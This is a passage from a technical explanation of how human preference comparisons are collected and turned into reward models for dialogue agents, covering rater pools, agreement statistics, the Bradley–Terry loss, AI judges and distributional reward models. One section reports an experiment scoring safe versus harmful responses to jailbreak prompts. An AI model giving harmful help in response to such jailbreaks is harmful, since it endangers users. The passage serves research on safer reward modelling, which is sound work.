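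Anthropic used nearly the same interface to collect data on harm, but for this data workers tried to provoke the assistant and chose the *more* harmful reply. This let them steer each conversation further toward harm. Bai and colleagues came to believe that choosing the more harmful reply also made it harder to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to have users mostly pick the better reply.

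Sparrow's raters did the equivalent task without writing anything. They read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next turns, which was added to the conversation. A model then wrote candidates for the *user's* next turn, and the raters picked the best of those too. DeepMind's prompt for this simulated user described someone deeply curious who asks natural follow-up questions.

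DeepMind collected about 49,900 comparisons for Sparrow. About 32,400 of them had four options, often a mix of answers with and without evidence. For training, the team split each choice into pairs, each containing the winner and one loser. A choice among four answers gives three such pairs but doesn't show which of the losers was second best.

Anthropic's workers judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, whereas a Sparrow rater has to guess what an imaginary user needs. But people who judge answers to their own messages may favour replies that agree with them. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether someone else should do the judging for this reason. He adds that having different people write and judge makes long conversations impractical, because the next message has to wait for the judgement. Having a model write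 the user's turns avoids the delay, but makes the users less realistic.

### Ties, strength and "all bad"

If raters must pick one of two answers, their choice is close to random when both are equally good, and it could teach the model to give a particular kind of terrible answer when both are terrible. Developers have handled these cases in different ways.

Anthropic gave workers no tie button. It told them to choose near the middle of the scale when two replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. It discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so the reward model's training data did not show whether a worker had found one reply much better or only moderately better.

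DeepMind allowed ties in some of its data collection for Sparrow, and trained the reward model to treat tied answers as equally likely to be chosen. Raters could also mark every answer as bad. In that case, DeepMind trained the reward model as if the rater had chosen an extra, unseen answer with an average score. This teaches the reward model that all the answers shown were below average, whereas an ordinary comparison only records which answer the rater preferred.

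*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA. Raters chose among six levels, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two explaining why. They could also say that neither response was valid. NVIDIA removed any example that received even one such vote, whereas DeepMind trained on its equivalent "all bad" marks.

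Three to five people judge each NVIDIA example, and the team keeps the three judgements that agree most. If those three differ by more than two points, the team drops the example. Otherwise, it averages them and rounds the result to a whole number. For example, −1, +1 and +1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, a tie, although raters weren't allowed to choose 0 themselves. NVIDIA publishes the tied examples but doesn't train its reward models on them.

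### Who the raters were

About 20 workers produced most of Anthropic's early data, as part of a pool that grew to about 30. Roughly half of the pool came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic accepted only people in the US with the platform's "Masters" qualification, and half came from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, partly because they were paid per task rather than per hour, which encouraged quicker conversations.

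DeepMind recruited raters in the UK who were native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree. Among them, 81% were white and 61% were between 25 and 44. Before starting, each rater did 5 to 10 practice tasks and saw the researchers' answers with explanations. DeepMind also mixed in examples with a clearly correct choice, and used data only from raters who got at least 75% of them right.

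GopherCite used a stricter standard, taking its training data only from "super raters", contractors who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons. Menick and colleagues added to this pool throughout the project.

NVIDIA's dataset has by far the largest group of raters, more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Raters of scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. They were allowed to search the web to check facts but not to use language models.

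### What agreement figures mean

Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers on about 63% of comparisons. Sparrow's raters agreed with one another 67% of the time, not counting ties. The two figures look similar, but Anthropic's workers had two options and Sparrow's raters had three, so guessing would produce 50% agreement in one case and 33% in the other. The κ formula from PARADISE, which corrects for chance, gives about 0.26 for Anthropic and 0.5 for Sparrow. (Glaese and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, presumably because raters chose some options more often than others, which makes agreement by chance more likely.)

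Even 63% agreement can be enough to train on. Suppose that every comparison has a correct answer, and that each rater finds it independently with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.63 when p is about three quarters. One rater's choice would be wrong about a quarter of the time, but the majority choice of three raters would be right about 85% of the time. A reward model gets a similar benefit from seeing many comparisons of the same kind, as long as the errors are random.

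Bai and colleagues report that workers frequently preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, even though the instructions warned them to be very suspicious of links. If most raters make this mistake, collecting more labels only strengthens the evidence for the wrong preference, and the agreement figure would go up.

Other comparisons may not have a correct answer. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports on 23 cases, 21 of which involved disagreement. Pairs of human raters chose the same overall winner in 246 of 396 judgements (62%). They agreed on which answer did better on a particular attribute in 1,003 of 1,087 judgements (92%). The raters mostly saw the same differences between answers but gave them different weight. Some of these differences between people are lasting, and the next section discusses them.

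Low agreement may also mean that the raters have a harder task. When Anthropic had workers review each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to decide between the replies. Selecting workers by agreement could have removed the people who asked the most demanding questions.

High agreement figures need just as much care. Raters had to reach GopherCite's 85% to join, so the figure shows that the training data reflect the researchers' idea of a good answer. That is an advantage if the researchers are right, but it doesn't show how much ordinary people would agree about the answers. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, but they calculated it after removing outlying judgements and the most disputed examples, and their version of kappa penalises small disagreements only lightly. The figure describes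 the cleaned dataset, not how often two raters agree on a new comparison.

### How the question changes the answer

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether the wording of the question affects people's choices. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gets 50 points for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. A path that collects coins while heading away from the goal may earn more points than one that heads straight towards it, even though the second path shows better play.

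The researchers gave each of three groups a different question, with nine people in each group:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes moved people's choices towards the path with more points in the clip, by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making moved choices towards better play, but by so little that it could have been chance. In a second version of the game, with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant this question to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, but its only significant effect was an unintended shift towards good decision-making.

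These are small experiments with a game, and we can't assume that the effects would be the same size in conversations. But developers of dialogue agents ask raters different questions. A rater asked for the more "helpful and honest" reply, as Anthropic's workers were, might choose a frank "I don't know" over a confident guess, while the same rater might choose the guess if asked simply for the best reply, as Sparrow's raters were.

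Knowing what the data are for can also affect raters' choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would train an AI system. The researchers conclude that comparisons are better understood as survey responses than as measurements of a fixed preference, much as D'Alonzo and colleagues argued about RLHF in general.

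In NVIDIA's data, raters mostly said that one response was clearly better on general, scientific and coding questions, but mostly gave weak preferences on questions in languages other than English. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies managing the raters, Scale AI and Translated, may have trained them to express their preferences differently. The multilingual questions may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses.

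### Open datasets and arenas

Most human comparisons belong to the companies that paid for them. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He describes NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 examples. About 46% are general questions, and the rest involve science, code or languages other than English. The responses come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so they are increasingly unlike what current models write.

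Arenas collect comparisons from volunteers. In the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users send a message, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote between them. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to data analysis. A user uploads data with a task and selects one model, and the site adds a second. The site shows the two finished reports in random order and hides the models' names until the user votes. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

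Unlike Sparrow's raters and most paid workers, these voters have a real task and know what they wanted. They can also tick reasons for their choice, and the most common reason was that the winning report was more complete. Reports with more figures and tables were more likely to win, even after Sun and colleagues accounted for which models had written them. The votes can't show whether the extra figures helped users understand their data or only made the report look thorough.

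### AI judges

Developers usually justify replacing raters with AI judges by citing how often the two agree. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result by Zheng and colleagues, in which strong AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat. According to *MindTailor* (2026), the same researchers found that people agreed with each other about 81% of the time if ties were left out, but only about 63% if ties were counted. It is therefore hard to interpret an agreement figure without knowing how ties were treated.

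More recent agreement figures vary with the task. Agreement is high when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge agreed 86.7% of the time on whether a response broke a specific rule in a rubric, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (88.9%). Agreement is also higher when one option is clearly better. *SABER-Math* (2026), which tests search results for mathematics, reports 78% agreement overall and 86.3% for pairs far apart in the ranking. For overall quality in conversations with caregivers, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) found that preferences derived from an AI judge's scores matched the majority of three human raters 81.3% of the time.

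Agreement with experts also depends on which AI model is the judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4 on only 50%. Although the first two had similar raw agreement, their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.44 and 0.27. All three judges were much stricter than the experts. They agreed with 89–98% of the experts' decisions that an answer failed a rubric item, but with only 22–49% of the decisions that it passed.

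Many of these studies compare the AI judge with a majority or average of several people, which makes the judge look better than it is. In the simple model above, a rater who agrees with any one colleague 63% of the time would agree with the majority of three colleagues about 68% of the time, because the majority makes fewer mistakes. An AI judge that agreed with the majority 68% of the time would therefore be no better than one more rater.

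*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, while an AI judge matched the human majority 72% of the time. A fairer test removes one person from the group and checks whether that person or the AI agrees more with the rest. The AI did at least as well in 84.1% of these tests, so its advantage on this task didn't come only from comparing the AI with a majority and people with each other.

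He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, ran a similar test on three sets of human ratings from software engineering, and the AI judges did worse there. The best judges from the original studies all scored below the matched human baseline overall. AI judges sometimes appeared to beat people on items where the raters disagreed, but part of that effect comes from selecting those items. Selecting for disagreement guarantees that each rater agrees poorly with the others, but it doesn't lower an outsider's agreement with them in the same way. When He and colleagues put a human in the outsider's place for disputed summaries of code, that person seemed to have the same advantage. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the original judges, which included GPT-4. All the ratings were of code and its documentation,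 so the result may not hold for conversations.

AI judges can also differ from people in consistent ways. Sun and colleagues gave 500 of their pairs of reports to three AI judges. Users chose the report with more figures 13% more often than the judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges gave more weight to validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. Their choice might be better for a user who can't check the statistics, even though it predicts that user's vote less well.

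Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily bring the result closer to human choices. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites one study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched people's judgments better than a single large judge did. But in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI answers, the pooled votes of eight AI judges predicted people's choices less well than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

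## From choices to a score: the reward model

Raters see only a small share of what a dialogue agent writes. The reward model has to turn their choices into a score for any answer, including those nobody has judged. Most of the projects described so far do this with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B with odds of 3 to 1, and answer B over answer C with odds of 2 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that these odds multiply, so raters should choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each answer then has a position on a line, and the distance between two answers is the logarithm of the odds:

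log (P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A in conversation x. The two probabilities add up to 1, so solving for the first gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

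Elo ratings in chess work the same way but use a different unit. An Elo gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one point of the reward model's score equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues use this conversion to report comparisons between whole models in Elo points.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. For a comparison that answer w won and answer l lost, the loss is

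loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

and training lowers its average over all comparisons. The loss is 0.31 if the winner's score is 1 point higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the winner's score is 1 point lower. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. That is 27% when the winner was already 1 point ahead and 73% when it was 1 point behind. Confident mistakes therefore change the model most.

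The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer in a conversation leaves every prediction unchanged. The added constant can differ between conversations because raters never compare answers from different conversations. A useless answer in one conversation might therefore score 4 while an excellent answer in another scores 1. Bai and colleagues call the scores "not directly meaningful", so they looked at differences between scores when they tested their reward model for gender bias.

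A large gap, likewise, only shows that raters reliably choose one answer over the other, not that it is much more useful.

### Getting a score out of a language model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A final step turns the numbers at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers remove this step and replace it with a single weighted sum,

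r(x, y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

where the h's are the numbers at the last token of the answer and the w's are new weights. They use the last token because the model reads from left to right, so only that position can reflect the whole conversation and the whole answer. Nakano and colleagues started from the version of WebGPT that they had trained on demonstrations, and Glaese and colleagues started from Chinchilla.

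For each comparison, the same network scores both answers, and training adjusts the new weights and the network's existing parameters to reduce the loss. DeepMind changed only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, so the preference model, the rule model and the policy could share the other 64 in memory. DeepMind also added 23,412 comparisons from GopherCite to its own Sparrow comparisons, and trained on the data once. A single pass is usual, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass can help.

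### Sparrow's loss

Sparrow's comparisons could have more than two options, ties, or no good answer at all, so DeepMind needed a more general loss:

L = α × L_class + (1 − α) × L_choice + β × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)²

L_choice = −log (e^(r_b) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + … + e^(rₙ)))

Here r₁ to rₙ are the scores of the options, r_b is the score of the one the rater chose, and α and β set how much each part counts. L_class concerns whether evidence supports an answer, which the next section covers. (The paper prints L_choice without its minus sign. Minimising that version would lower the scores of the winners.)

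The fraction inside L_choice is a softmax, which turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two options, it is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the chosen answer scores 1 and the other two score 0.2 and −2, the softmax gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.67, and the loss is 0.40.

That third answer could be a distractor, an answer to some other conversation that DeepMind picked at random and added to each comparison. Nearly all the real candidates respond to the conversation the rater sees, so the raters' choices contain little information about answers that don't. A reward model trained only on those choices might give a high score to a clear, polite answer to the wrong question. Because the distractor always loses, the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that don't fit the conversation.

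The unseen winner that DeepMind added when a rater marked every option as bad is a phantom option with a fixed score of 0. The loss is then

log (1 + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + … + e^(rₙ))

which falls as the scores of the real options fall. For two answers that both score 0 it is 1.10, and if both drop to −2 it is 0.24. Unlike an ordinary comparison, this loss changes when every score rises by the same amount, so it helps to fix where zero is.

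For a tie, the target gives every option equal probability. With two options, the loss is lowest when their scores are equal. Nakano and colleagues treated ties the same way in WebGPT, labeling them 50%.

The last term, β × (r₁ + … + rₙ)², keeps scores centred on zero without shrinking the gaps between them. Scores of 3 and −3 add up to zero and incur no penalty, while scores of 3 and 1 incur a penalty of 16β. The term also partly counteracts the phantom option, since it penalises the reward model for giving low scores to every answer in a bad set.

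A score of zero then roughly represents an average answer in DeepMind's data, and a positive score represents a better one. This is more informative than a plain Bradley–Terry score, but it still isn't an absolute measure of helpfulness, because a poor answer could score above zero if most answers in the data were poor.

### Calibration and accuracy

A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each answer. For example, among pairs with a score gap of 1, raters should pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues checked this on comparisons held back from training. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning raters agreed with it a little more often than it predicted.

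Bai and colleagues' reward models were less accurate when both answers had high scores. They give three reasons, which they can't separate with their data: good answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. The reward model therefore gives less reliable guidance as the agent improves, which is one reason Anthropic kept collecting comparisons of newer models' answers.

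Anthropic's largest reward model learned from workers' choices, but on about 320 test comparisons it agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This fits the earlier point that many comparisons average out raters' random errors. On another set of comparisons, written by Anthropic's researchers, the reward model picked the better answer 86% of the time, while another research group reported an average human score of 75%. In its three most confident mistakes, it chose a polished but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a question about US presidential elections, it scored an answer describing an Electoral College with 270 electors (there are 538) far higher than one that admitted ignorance and suggested a Google search. This mistake may be partly explained by the fact that the researchers wrote both answers, while the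 reward model had trained only on text written by models.

Reward models become more accurate with more data, but slowly. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of WebGPT's reward model by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling its parameters added only about 0.4. They trained on around 16,000 comparisons, so if the trend continued, gaining another 10 points would take roughly 750,000 in total. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data or the model grew by a given factor.

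Anthropic's comparisons are still hard to predict. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on them, and none reached an AUC of 0.74. When they also gave the models each answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal, the best AUC rose to 0.84. These properties were already in the text, so the models had apparently not learned them well from the choices alone.

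### Benchmarks for reward models

Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three others, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth part has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, the reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it does better if the correct answers get similar scores.

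The best system in the 2025 paper was an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, which beat much larger general-purpose models acting as judges:

| | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
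| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |

Scores depend heavily on the benchmark. Another Skywork model, based on Qwen3 8B, scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists the same model at 93.7 on the original RewardBench and 73.4 on JudgeBench, which tests objective judgements on difficult tasks.

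A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good dialogue agent either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results in training. Scores on RewardBench 2 better predict which reward models are useful for reranking. For reinforcement learning, however, Malik and colleagues found that results can get much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

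### Reward models that compare and reason

A generative reward model writes its judgement as text instead of producing a number through a new output layer. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, describe three versions. A pointwise judge rates one answer at a time, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks a whole set. They tested all three with 13 models of at most 8 billion parameters on four parts of RewardBench 2. On average, the judges found the best of four answers only 17–21% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, so small models need training before they can do this job.

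With training, pairwise judgement can work well. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter language model that its developers trained first with a pointwise reward model and then with a pairwise one. Its score on Arena-Hard V2, a test with difficult user requests, rose from 60.2 to 66.6 in the first stage and to 73.8 in the second. Pairwise judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the team penalised its reward model for changing its verdict when the answers swapped places. If g(A, B) is the predicted advantage of A when A comes first, the penalty is the average of

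(g(A, B) + g(B, A))²

which is zero when swapping the answers exactly reverses the prediction.

Many recent reward models also write out their reasoning before they judge. This seems to help most on problems with a checkable answer. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), generative models reached over 90% accuracy on mathematical reasoning, compared with about 70% for most scalar models. Scalar models still took most of the top places overall. Some designs combine the two approaches. The reward model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) writes a rubric and an evaluation of each answer, and a second model then calculates the scores from its internal representation of that text. *RRC* (2026) uses a generative model only to rank the answers and builds the reward from the ranking.

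A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare pairs of creative writing samples. Some judges reasoned before answering, and others answered at once. A larger judge, trained on votes on Reddit stories, supplied the correct labels and later rated the policies. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak rating.

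With 4-billion-parameter models, the peaks were 961 and 803 Elo points, and the policy trained by the reasoning judge later fell to 501. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The larger judge also answered without reasoning, which might have favoured judges that did the same. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the result is a good reason to test reward models by the policies they produce.

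### The assumptions behind the score

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that an answer has the same score whichever answers it is compared with. Choices among several answers can easily violate this. Suppose raters see one long answer and two nearly identical short ones. Half choose the long answer, and the rest split evenly between the short ones. DeepMind split each choice into pairs, so in its data the long answer would beat each short one twice as often as it lost. The long answer would then score about 0.7 higher, even though raters would be evenly divided if they compared it with only one of the short answers.

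As Lambert explains in *Lecture 8*, a theoretical argument for reducing preferences to one number comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern. They proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. For instance, the person must be able to compare any two options, and the preferences must be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold for raters, because their preferences change over time, depend on how a question is framed and involve many qualities at once.

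Several qualities are enough to break transitivity. Suppose a rater picks whichever answer is better on at least two of accuracy, brevity and warmth:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | C | A | B |
| Warmth | B | C | A |

A rater may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley–Terry model fits it best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every comparison. A pairwise judge can represent the cycle, but the policy then has no best answer to learn.

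The assumption that raters' errors follow a logistic curve matters much less. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone uses the bell-shaped normal distribution instead, and with suitable scaling the two models' predictions never differ by more than about one percentage point. More generally, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then with enough data the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers correctly under most ordinary error distributions, including the normal one. Anthropic's helpfulness model is well calibrated, which also suggests that the logistic curve is close enough.

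Errors matter when workers repeat them across answers of the same kind. Anthropic's workers tended to overrate replies with broken links, and an error like this raises the score of every such reply.

### When raters want different things

Training one reward model on everyone's choices also assumes that raters share one scale. Suppose that 70% of raters mildly prefer a brief answer to some question, while the other 30% badly need a detailed one:

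| Group | Share of raters | Value of brief answer | Value of detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers brevity | 70% | 1 | 0 |
| Needs detail | 30% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 0.7 | 3.0 |

The detailed answer does far more good on average. But if everyone consistently chooses what they prefer, the brief answer wins 70% of comparisons, and its score ends up higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The choices would be the same if detail were worth only 0.1 to the second group, or if everyone slightly preferred brevity and sometimes chose the detailed answer by mistake.

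Inconsistent choices reveal a little more. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with the values in the table. People in the first group then choose the brief answer only 73% of the time, while those in the second group almost always choose the detailed one. The brief answer wins about 51% of comparisons overall, and the gap shrinks to 0.05. The data now reflect the weakness of the majority's preference, but not the full strength of the minority's need. The minority already chooses the detailed answer almost every time, so a value of 20 would give almost the same data as a value of 10.

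Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who are mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most students but seriously harms those who need the grant.

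They prove that with hidden context, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often. Suppose the example above also includes two rambling answers. The majority ranks them last, but the minority prefers them to the brief answer because they contain some of the detail. The brief answer still beats each of the other three 70% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.70. The detailed answer beats the brief one only 30% of the time but always beats the rambling ones, so its count is 0.77. The reward model now scores the detailed answer higher, although 70% of raters still prefer the brief one. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the raters saw.

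Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants to help a favourite answer can vote against its closest rival in every comparison, even when the other answer is worse.

Fitting the scores differently can't fully solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Absolute ratings could recover it in principle, because the second group could report its 10. But raters would need a common scale, and they could exaggerate. The researchers also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

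It's harder to say how much these problems affect real dialogue agents, partly because most datasets don't record enough about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an attempt to fix this. Its 1,500 participants included samples representative of the UK and US populations. Each filled in a survey about their background and the behaviour they wanted from an AI, and the dataset links every rating to the participant's profile. The researchers didn't tell participants what makes a good answer, and they sought conversations about values and controversial topics. They report that opinions differ more on subjective topics than on objective ones. This suggests pooling raters is safer for Sparrow's factual questions than for advice or politics.

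Some disagreement comes from people judging inconsistently rather than from differences between them. In the study of personal memories described earlier, participants who repeated a judgement three days later reversed about a quarter of even their strong preferences. A developer who treats all disagreement as real differences will therefore partly be fitting random error, though treating it all as noise would override minorities.

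### Social-choice objections and replies

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result, Arrow's impossibility theorem, is that no voting rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few basic fairness requirements at once. Lambert and other researchers argued in a 2024 position paper that developers should use this theory to decide whose feedback counts and how to combine it. A reward model already combines raters' preferences by some rule, whether or not its developers chose that rule deliberately.

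*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far the result can fall short of what would be best for people on average. If all raters share the same values, the Bradley–Terry model can recover those values from enough comparisons, up to an added constant. If raters have different values and each provides only one or a few comparisons, there is no way to sort them into groups and fit a reward model to each. The paper also shows that random variation in people's choices makes the problem less severe than classic voting theory suggests, as in the example where the gap shrank from 0.85 to 0.05. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

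### Distributional and personalised reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss for a comparison that A won against B is

loss = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s suggests that people disagree about the answer for reasons the reward model can't see.

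They tested this on Anthropic's data, where some workers had judged helpfulness and others harm. Training one reward model on both kinds of comparison makes the question each worker answered a hidden context. The researchers then showed the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an agent into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful:

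| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model in the table predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. Using its average score gave worse results than the ordinary model. The improvement came from using a cautious score, the first percentile of the predicted distribution, which penalises answers that some raters would probably consider very bad. The experiment tested which response the reward models preferred, and didn't involve training an agent with them.

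A distributional model can show that people disagree about an answer, but not which answer a particular user needs. A personalised reward model also takes information about the user as input, so in the 70/30 example it could prefer the brief answer for one user and the detailed answer for another. So far such predictions are not very accurate. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models prefer answers that follow a particular user's rubric to answers that violate it, and the best model was right 75.9% of the time. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers. Part of the difficulty is that the trained raters agreed only moderately, and most were presumably judging on behalf of someone else. The researchers suggest that, ideally, the user who receives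 the answer should judge it.

Some of this context can be made part of the conversation, either because the user asks for a detailed explanation or because the agent asks how much detail they want. An ordinary reward model can then take it into account. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested how well reward models do this. They had language models write four answers to the same request in different styles, then a prompt to suit each answer. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models scored the suitable answer higher in about 70% of pairs, but scored it highest of all four only 49% of the time.

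## Comparing answers with and without retrieved evidence

A rater who doesn't know a subject may not notice that a fluent answer is wrong. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind addressed this by having their systems find a passage on the web and show it beside the answer, so that raters could check the answer against it. This made factual claims easier to judge, but raters could also be impressed by the passage itself.

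### Plausible, supported, true and preferred

Before choosing between two GopherCite answers, DeepMind's raters judged whether each was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if the evidence is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. A supported answer can still be false, and raters don't always prefer a true answer.

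| The answer is | But it isn't | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Supported | Asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gives a date in March 1977. The lyrics it quotes contain no date. |
| Supported | True | Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite says "wings" and quotes a page about the company's slogan. |
| True | Preferred | A correct one-line answer loses to a longer one with a mistake that the rater misses. |

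The table's examples about the poem and Red Bull come from Menick and colleagues, and the other is invented. An answer can also have a later property in the table without an earlier one. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. Its quotation supported this claim, but the reply wasn't plausible because it didn't explain anything. "Red Bull can't make you grow wings" is true, but there may be no web page to quote in support of it.

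### Why a passage makes judging easier

Suppose an answer says the ancestors of domestic goats came from western Asia. If it gives no evidence, a rater who doesn't know this has to search for it, choose a source and decide whether to believe it. If the answer quotes a page about the history of goats, the rater only has to read the quoted sentence and check whether it matches the answer.

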